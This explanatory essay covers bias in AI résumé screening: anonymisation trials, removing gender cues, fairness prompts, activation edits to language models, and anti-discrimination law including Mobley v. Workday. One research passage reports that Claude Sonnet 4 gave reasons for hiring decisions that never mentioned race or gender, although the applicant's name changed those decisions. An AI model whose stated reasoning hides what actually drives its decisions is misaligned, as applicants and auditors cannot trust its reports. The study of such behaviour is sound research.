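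The effects were larger for minority women (8.6%) and minority men (5.8%). They were largest for an Indigenous woman (22.2%), but that figure comes from a single CV. The participants knew they were in a study and that nobody would get the job, so they may have been more careful to favour diversity than usual. Hiscox and colleagues found the same results after excluding the few participants who might have guessed the study's purpose.

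Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023), in *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, studied 13 job titles for which the City of Helsinki made anonymisation compulsory in 2020. Managers chose whom to interview from summaries that left out the name, address, age, language skills and place of education. The policy appears to have eliminated the hiring gap between applicants with foreign and Finnish names, without affecting how long recruits stayed or what they earned. But the anonymised openings led to only 62 hires, and about 7% of the city's applicants had foreign-sounding first names, so the result probably depends on a few people. The city had also dropped its plan to choose the anonymised openings at random.

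Helsinki's managers could not opt out, which may explain why the result differs from the French one. Helsinki also removed more cues, including languages and schools. The economist Ulf Rinne argues in *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* that the effect depends mainly on how the employer treated minority applicants before. Anonymisation helps them if the employer was discriminating against them, hurts them if it was favouring them, and otherwise changes little. It may also only postpone discrimination until the interview. In Gothenburg, Sweden, anonymous applications helped immigrants get interviews but not jobs, and helped women get both.

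The same reasoning applies to language models. Most recent models either show no detectable gap or slightly favour Black applicants and women, so removing names would more often take away a small advantage than a penalty. An employer can check whether a model favours or penalises these applicants by running the same applications through it with and without names, which is much cheaper than a trial with recruiters.

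### Stripping gender from résumés

A program can often infer an applicant's group even without the name, so an employer might want to delete other cues too. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) tested this in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*. From 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms, they matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar skills, degrees and experience. They then trained classifiers to guess gender as they removed more and more of the text.

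AUROC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. A simple classifier based on individual words scored 0.85 on the full résumés and 0.78 without names, email addresses and links. Deleting words such as "waitress" and "fraternity" reduced the score to 0.75, and deleting hobbies made almost no further difference. BigBird, an early language model that takes context into account, scored 0.82 on the same stripped text.

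The researchers then deleted the words that had helped BigBird most:

| Further words deleted | AUROC for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

They also trained a screening program to predict which applicants the firms had called back. Its predictions got worse only after the AUROC for gender had fallen to about 0.7, which took roughly 10,000 deletions. The screener was useless by the time gender was almost unrecoverable.

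Some of the words that revealed gender can also describe what a person knows how to do. "Pediatric" and "secretarial" pointed to women, and "mechanical" and "forklift" to men. Few IT employers would need "ballet" or "skincare", which also pointed to women. Removing cues that are spread through whole sentences loses even more information because, as Chen and Xiao point out, the entire passage has to go.

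The exact trade-off is uncertain. Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the gender classifier on the stripped résumés, and retraining might have enabled it to predict gender from other clues. Retraining the screener might also have recovered some of its accuracy. The screener was built to predict recruiters' past decisions, so if those recruiters favoured men, some of the accuracy it lost had come from reproducing that preference, which a fair employer would not want.

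### Telling the model to be fair

An instruction in the prompt is very easy to add and leaves the résumé unchanged. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, describe two experiments from 2023 in which such instructions worked well. They suspected that the tests had been too simple, so they tried four instructions on information technology résumés from an earlier study. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second, taken from one of the 2023 experiments, warned emphatically against favouring or penalising any group. The third told the model to check its hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a long statement of fairness principles.

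In the simple test, the prompt contained little besides the résumé and the instruction. Averaged over the four instructions, every model's racial gap was below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added realistic details about the employer, such as its name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gaps in favour of Black applicants were much larger:

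| Model | Legal reminder | Emphatic warning | Check assumptions | Fairness principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |

No instruction worked best for every model. Of the instructions, the legal reminder left the smallest gap with GPT-4o but the largest with Claude Sonnet 4. The highest average gap for any model was nearly 12 points in favour of Black applicants. The models generally favoured women over men too, usually by less. Meta's careers page praised diversity, which might have encouraged the models to prefer Black applicants and women, but the gaps remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages.

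Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning first removed most of the racial gap. The gap returned, at an average of 4.6 to 7.8 points, when the prompt also said to accept only applicants in the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's name and pronouns, and found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning. In one example, it accepted Tamika Williams, saying her military IT skills were "transferable", and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company.

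Lower acceptance rates may explain part of this pattern. The details and the top-10% rule both made models accept fewer applicants, so more applicants were borderline and a slight preference could decide more cases. Mistral, for example, accepted 87% of applicants in the simple test, which left little room for a gap, but only 40% once the prompt described Meta. Acceptance rates can't explain the whole pattern, though, because Claude Sonnet 4 had very different racial gaps at similar rates. It accepted about 79% of applicants in the simple test with the legal reminder, and the gap was 0.5 points. It accepted about 82% in the Meta test with the instruction to check assumptions, and the gap was 7.5 points.

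The four instructions didn't remove the gap, but they may have reduced it. Every prompt contained one of them, so the experiment can't show how large the gap would have been without them. The smaller hiring gaps that Arcuschin and colleagues found, in the same direction, came from the same set of résumés.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Vohra and Ravikiran's small test of newer models found no racial gap in hiring, but Karvonen and Marks's results are a reason to repeat it with a real job description and a realistic acceptance rate. An employer who relies on a fairness instruction should test it in the exact prompt they use, and again whenever the prompt or the model changes.

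### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove information about race and gender from the model's internal representations. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in this space, so moving an activation in one of these directions makes the model treat the text as, for example, more honest or more negative.

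To find the direction for race, the researchers ran each model on short, artificial decision scenarios about people identified as Black or White. They averaged the activations at each layer for the two groups, giving r₁ and r₂, and calculated

u = (r₁ − r₂) / σ,

where σ is how much each number normally varies. They then scaled u to a length of 1. The division stops a few highly variable numbers from dominating the result. The midpoint between the groups along this direction is

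b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u).

When the model later processes a résumé, the edit replaces every activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

Here v · u is the activation's position along the race direction. The edit moves this position to the midpoint, b, and leaves the activation's components at right angles to that direction unchanged. In an invented two-dimensional example, u is (0.6, 0.8) and the two groups average 5 and 1 along it, so b is 3. The activation (7, 1) has position 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, typical of the first group. The edit subtracts 2u and gives (5.8, −0.6), whose position is 3. An activation typical of the second group would also end up at 3, so the next layer could no longer use this direction to distinguish the groups.

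The researchers did the same for gender and applied both edits to every token in every layer. They had earlier tried setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint, but this left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers used four open-weight models. These are the gaps in the Meta test in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean that the model favoured Black applicants or women.

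| Model | Race, before | Race, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +11.6 | −0.6 | +6.8 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.3 | +0.2 | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.8 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | +2.1 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.5 |

The edit also nearly eliminated the racial gaps in a test with General Motors as the employer and a highly selective standard. Some gaps were larger than the averages, however. With one instruction, the edited Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points, and with another it favoured men by 3.2 points.

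To measure any loss in performance, the researchers tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

The edit also had a less visible drawback, because it changed how many applicants the models accepted. Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate in the Meta test rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but this increase is too large for that explanation. Before the edit, the model had accepted about 48% of White and 59% of Black applicants, so treating everyone like the favoured group would have produced a rate of about 59%. The edit must have altered something else in the model's judgment. An exam on academic subjects doesn't measure whether the edited model still recognises the better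 applicant. An auditor would need to test that with pairs of résumés with different qualifications, like those Castleman and colleagues used.

### When the cue is a college

Karvonen and Marks also tested the edit on résumés without names. They added a line saying that the applicant belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one in the same two cities (Georgetown or Emory). Before the edit, all four models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, by an average of 7.6 points for Mistral and Gemma 3 12B and by 2 to 3 points for the other two. After the edit, Mistral favoured applicants from the mostly White colleges by 1 point and Gemma 3 12B favoured them by 2.1. The gaps for the other two models were 1 point or less.

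The edit worked on colleges, although it wasn't designed for them, probably because the model turns different cues into a similar internal signal. If "Lakisha" and "Morehouse" both move activations along the race direction, editing that direction weakens the effect of both. Nobody has to list every college, club and neighbourhood that might reveal race, whereas anonymisation requires finding each cue in the text.

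The result is also evidence about why the models preferred these colleges. If the preference had been based only on the quality of Howard's teaching, editing the race direction should have left most of it intact. But that direction may also carry other information that tends to go with race, such as social class or a college's reputation. Editing an unrelated direction in the same way would be a useful check. If that also shrank the gap, race would explain less of the result.

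Removing a direction doesn't stop a classifier from guessing the group. Parasurama and Sedoc tested an older method that removes a gender direction from the lists of numbers representing individual words, and the AUROC for predicting gender fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to stop the decision from depending on the group. An edited model might still contain enough information for a classifier to guess an applicant's race.

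It is uncertain how widely such edits carry over. Karvonen and Marks found the directions in artificial scenarios, and they also worked on real résumés, with other employers and a different kind of cue. But they report that Nguyen and Tan, using another method on two smaller models earlier in 2025, removed only about half of the racial bias, and that those edits transferred poorly between prompts. Both the method and the models differed, so it is hard to say which explains the weaker results. Karvonen and Marks's edits also cover only differences between Black and White people and between men and women, so there is no reason to expect them to remove a preference between Chinese provinces or Indian castes. An employer who uses a commercial model through its developer's website usually cannot edit it and would have to rely on the developer.

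### Hiding the group from the screener but not from the auditor

Deleting every cue to a group usually does more harm than good, because the last cues removed are often qualifications. Parasurama and Sedoc conclude that developers should consider constraints that explicitly use gender. Their example is LinkedIn's recruiting software, which adjusts search results to produce a certain gender distribution. Such a constraint can correct a gap without identifying the words that caused it, but it requires a record or estimate of each applicant's gender, and it may change individual applicants' rankings because of their gender.

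Even an employer that wants its screener to ignore group membership needs to record it somewhere. Without such records, an auditor has to estimate race from names and addresses, which introduces errors, and if the employer has deleted those too, the auditor may have nothing to estimate it from. Keeping the information in a separate file avoids most of this problem. Helsinki hid applicants' names from its managers until they had chosen whom to interview, but kept the names in its database. Kanninen and colleagues could therefore use them to check whether the policy had helped the people it was meant for.

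## When is the use of a proxy unlawful?

An American employer can be liable for relying on a neutral-looking cue under two legal theories. One is disparate treatment, where the employer deliberately used the cue as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The other is disparate impact, where the cue disproportionately excluded a group and the employer had no adequate business reason for using it. A correlation between the cue and the group is not enough to establish liability under either theory.

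### Proving a purpose

In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company dismissed a 62-year-old a few weeks before he reached the ten years of service he needed for a pension. The Supreme Court held that dismissing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination, even though people with long service tend to be older. But the Court added that an employer who targets people close to a pension because it assumes they are old may be using pension status as a proxy for age. Whether the age discrimination law forbids the dismissal depends on the employer's reason.

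Lawmakers or employers can know that a rule will harm a group without intending the harm. Massachusetts once gave military veterans absolute preference for many government jobs, when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the preference because nobody had shown that legislators adopted it to keep women out. That case concerned the Constitution, but courts apply a similar standard to employers.

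Discriminatory intent is hard to prove when a language model makes the decision. An auditor might prove that a model marks down graduates of Howard University, but the developers may never have noticed, and the employer probably knows even less about the model. A lawyer could argue that a program that lowers a score because of a Black-sounding name treats people differently by race regardless of anyone's intent, but American courts have usually looked for a person's intent.

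### Business necessity

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company required new recruits to its better-paid departments to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the rule were doing the same jobs well, and the company had never checked whether the diploma or the tests predicted performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory purpose.

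Congress wrote this approach into Title VII in 1991. Under the statute, the applicants must first identify a particular practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and a business necessity. If it does, the applicants can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt an equally good alternative that excludes fewer of them.

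Suppose a bank's screening program rejects anyone with a gap of more than a year in their employment history, and Black applicants have such gaps more often. To justify the rule, the bank would need evidence about the job, for example that cashiers with long gaps make more errors. Showing that managers dislike gaps, or that the program learned to avoid them from past decisions, would not be enough. If the bank had good evidence, the applicants might reply that asking people to explain their gaps would work equally well and exclude fewer Black applicants.

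The defence varies with the characteristic. For age, an employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. Under Title VII, people who prove intent can claim damages for distress and, from private employers, punitive damages, while those who prove only an unjustified effect are mostly limited to remedies such as back pay.

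### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on these questions is against Workday, a California company whose software handles job applications for thousands of employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer rejected him, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His résumé listed a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, and his graduation year, 1995.

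Workday argued that the discrimination laws cover employers, not the companies that sell them software. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal law defines an employer to include "any agent of" an employer, and the complaint plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet maker is not an agent, because its program plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

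Lin also asked Workday about a vendor that sells employers a tool secretly designed to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the design to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if vendors could not be liable as agents, nobody would be liable in such a case. The argument is persuasive for a vendor that designs such a tool on purpose, but less so for the developer of a general-purpose language model that an employer has adapted to screening, which the order did not consider.

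The order also distinguished the ability to infer a trait from the intent to discriminate, much as researchers do. Lin accepted that Workday's tools could plausibly have inferred Mobley's race and age from his college and graduation year. But she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because, even if Workday knew that its tools had discriminatory effects, that would not show it intended them. Mobley may ask to restore these claims if he finds evidence of intent. His disparate impact claims went ahead.

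Other applicants have since joined him and added claims. The main federal claims stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Applicants | Intentional discrimination | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Dismissed in 2024 | Continuing |
| Asian American | – | Dismissed in June 2026 |
| Aged 40 or over | Dismissed in 2024 | Continuing |
| Disabled | – | Continuing |
| Women | – | Continuing |

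According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, the court rejected the Asian American claim because the plaintiff had added it without permission, not on its merits.

### The rulings of 2026

On March 6, Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held the opposite, so the Supreme Court may eventually have to decide. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

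On June 22, she allowed claims under California's discrimination law, including claims by applicants who live outside the state. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Maatman and colleagues explain that, under California law, Workday would be directly liable for its own part in screening, whether or not its customers were also liable. A vendor based in California may therefore have to meet the state's standards for applicants anywhere in the country.

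The same ruling let a claim about proxies for illness proceed. One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, has asthma and has survived cancer. In March, Lin had dismissed her disability claim because the complaint did not explain how Workday's tools could discriminate against someone with her conditions. The amended complaint alleges that hiring tools can detect "proxy indicators" such as interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery.

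Workday disputed only whether Hughes had permission to add the new allegations, not whether they were sufficient, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, so the ruling does not show that the court found this theory convincing. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing had doubted in March that a screening tool could detect cancer or asthma. But in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, she also predicted that the general argument would succeed "with different facts".

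A disparate-impact claim may not require the tool to detect anyone's illness. Suppose 5% of applicants have a serious illness, and 30% of them have a long gap in employment, compared with 10% of everyone else. A program that rejects everyone with a long gap excludes ill applicants at three times the rate of others. Yet only about 14% of the people it rejects are ill, so a gap is a poor sign of illness. To win, Hughes would still have to show that Workday's tools penalise gaps.

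### What the court has not decided

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. At this early stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would plausibly amount to discrimination.

Mobley's rejections were enough to pass that test, but they are limited evidence of their cause. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday's software in 2024, or about 7.6 offers for every 100 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. But real chances vary widely between jobs and applicants, and millions of people apply, so some will have long runs of rejections without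 any discrimination. A run of rejections also cannot show whether race, age or something else was responsible.

The plaintiffs asked in September to represent nationwide classes of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Lin had provisionally approved that group in May 2025. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, applicants may have to sue one by one, which few could afford.

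Workday argues that the challenged features come from two different companies, that each employer configures them, and that there is no evidence that most of the 15,000 were ever scored. It also says that applicants reported being rejected or hearing nothing both from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Callback rates by race or age would be useful, but the comparison, as Bot Mutiny describes it, shows only that people who joined the lawsuit were unsuccessful with both kinds of employer. That could be true whether or not the features discriminate.

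Workday's own tests might help settle the matter, but the plaintiffs cannot see them. In May, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege covers the company's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The ruling gives companies a reason to test through their lawyers. It may encourage them to look for problems, but it also keeps the results from the people affected.

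Workday told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Even if that is true, it does not fully answer the claims. A qualification can also be a cue to race, as a degree from Morehouse is, and an unjustified effect on a protected group can be unlawful even when the tool does not use the protected trait.

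### Laws that name proxies

Two American states mention proxies in their rules on automated hiring. California's regulations took effect on October 1, 2025. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated Decision Systems* (2025) defines a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected one. This definition requires only a close correlation, so it would cover many ordinary details in a résumé. The regulations forbid employers to use automated systems or selection criteria that discriminate, but they do not ban proxies as such.

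Employers must keep data from automated decisions for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). That should make it easier for an applicant to find out what a program did. A court may consider whether and how well an employer tested its system for bias, but an untested system is not automatically unlawful. Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025) says that a bias audit "can help", which is closer to the rule than the statement by Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025), in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, that the regulations require anti-bias testing.

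Illinois law is more specific. Since January 1, 2026, it has been a civil rights violation for an employer there to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or "to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes", according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773*. The ban covers recruitment, hiring, promotion and dismissal.

It is unclear how much the words "as a proxy" limit the ban. In a statement from the Illinois House Democrats, one of the bill's backers said that it stops AI systems from considering ZIP codes at all, but the text bans only their use as a proxy. An employer who uses ZIP codes to estimate commuting times could argue that they stand in for distance, not race. If a court accepted this, an applicant could still rely on the separate ban on discriminatory effects. The proxy clause also mentions only ZIP codes, so a challenge to a program that avoided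 the same neighbourhoods by street or town would have to rely on the ban on discriminatory effects.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year and to publish the results. The auditor calculates the same ratios as under the four-fifths rule, for sex, race and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. The auditor doesn't have to find out which cues caused a gap.

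Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. The city's consumer protection agency checked 32 companies and found one that broke the rules. A state audit in December 2025 found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 and then postponed it. HR Dive reported in March 2026 that the version then due to take effect at the end of June would require employers who use high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. The federal government opposed the law, arguing in a December 2025 executive order that a ban on algorithmic discrimination could force AI models to give false results to equalise outcomes between groups.

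Programs that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on admissions are high-risk under the European Union's AI Act. Their developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and design the programs so that people can oversee them. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act already bans systems that infer race from biometric data such as a face, but not those that infer it from the text of a résumé. Europe's existing laws on direct and indirect discrimination already apply to decisions made with AI.

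### The case against disparate impact

While these states were extending the idea that an effect can be unlawful, the federal government was trying to abandon it. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in his case, citing its own guidance on hiring software, but it later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September 2025, the agency told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

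An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains the 1991 provisions, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still use them. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against the student lender Earnest. The main practical change is that the federal government is less likely to help applicants who cannot pay for a lawsuit.

Supporters of the order argue that unequal outcomes have many innocent causes, and that liability for them pushes employers to manage their results by race, which is itself discrimination. New Haven, Connecticut, faced this conflict after it gave firefighters a promotion exam. No Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the mostly White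 firefighters who had done well. An employer may take such a step only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact.

Supporters of disparate impact reply that an unequal outcome alone does not make employers liable, because they can defend a practice as a business necessity. They also point out that employers rarely admit to a discriminatory purpose, and that software has none. *Mobley* supports this point, since only the claims about effects have survived. The Court in *Ricci* said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before using it. An employer that found its screening program penalised gaps in employment could therefore correct the program before the next round of hiring, at much less legal risk than if it discarded the last round's results.

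### When recruiting for diversity counts as a proxy

The federal government still uses the idea of an unlawful proxy, but now applies it mainly to diversity programmes. In July 2025, the Justice Department issued guidance for organisations that receive federal funds, such as universities and hospitals. Under the guidance, a neutral criterion is an unlawful proxy if an organisation chooses it because it correlates with a protected characteristic, or uses it to help or harm a group. The examples include asking applicants about "lived experience" in a way that really assesses their ethnicity, and recruiting from particular places or institutions mainly because of their racial make-up. The guidance is not binding, but an organisation that ignores it may worry about losing its funding.

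Suppose a hospital in Detroit recruits nurses at five local colleges where most students are Black. The guidance would allow this if the hospital chose the colleges because graduates who live nearby tend to stay longer, but would treat the college as a proxy for race if the hospital chose them in order to hire more Black nurses. This applies the reasoning of *Hazen Paper* to a benefit instead of a dismissal, and it is somewhat persuasive. It would be hard to justify a law that forbids employers to avoid Howard graduates because they are Black but allows employers to prefer them for the same reason.

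The main objection is that a recruiting visit to Howard gives more people a chance to apply without rejecting anyone, and the hospital can still judge every applicant by the same standard. The objection is weaker if the hospital stops advertising elsewhere. Courts have also allowed public bodies to pursue diversity through neutral criteria. Boston once filled 80% of the places at its selective public schools by ranking pupils on their grades within each ZIP code. A federal appeals court upheld the plan in 2023, although some of the officials who adopted it had wanted to change the schools' racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, with two justices dissenting. The case concerned the Constitution and school admissions, so it doesn't settle what an employer may do under Title VII.

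### Where region or residence is protected

Title VII does not prohibit discrimination based on the part of the United States a person comes from, but regional origin sometimes overlaps with a characteristic that the law does cover. In 1980, a federal court in Louisiana held that Cajuns, descendants of French-speaking settlers from what is now eastern Canada, could claim national origin discrimination. Local law can go further, as in Cincinnati, which explicitly protects people of Appalachian origin.

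In 2009, a company in Stuttgart returned a job application to a woman who had grown up in East Germany. Someone had written "Ossi", a nickname for East Germans, and a minus sign on it. The city's labour court dismissed her discrimination claim in 2010 because German law protects ethnic origin and the court did not consider East Germans an ethnic group.

A Chinese applicant had more success in court after a resort company in Zhejiang rejected her in 2019, giving as its reason that she was from Henan, a province whose people often face prejudice elsewhere in China. China's employment law prohibits discrimination based on ethnicity, race, sex and religion, but the Hangzhou Internet Court read the list as open-ended. It found that her origin had nothing to do with the work and awarded her 10,000 yuan, then about $1,400. The company had written down its reason, but an applicant whom a language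 model ranked lower for the same reason would probably never know.

India's constitution forbids discrimination by place of birth or residence in government jobs, though Parliament may require residence in a state for some of them. France's labour code has forbidden discrimination by place of residence since 2014, including in private employment. It also protects a person's surname and their ability to speak a language other than French. An applicant rejected in France because of an address in a poor suburb does not have to show that the address stood in for ethnicity. But the code allows measures that favour residents of certain areas to promote equal treatment, so a French employer may be able to recruit in a deprived suburb for a reason that would be suspect in Detroit under the Justice Department's guidance.
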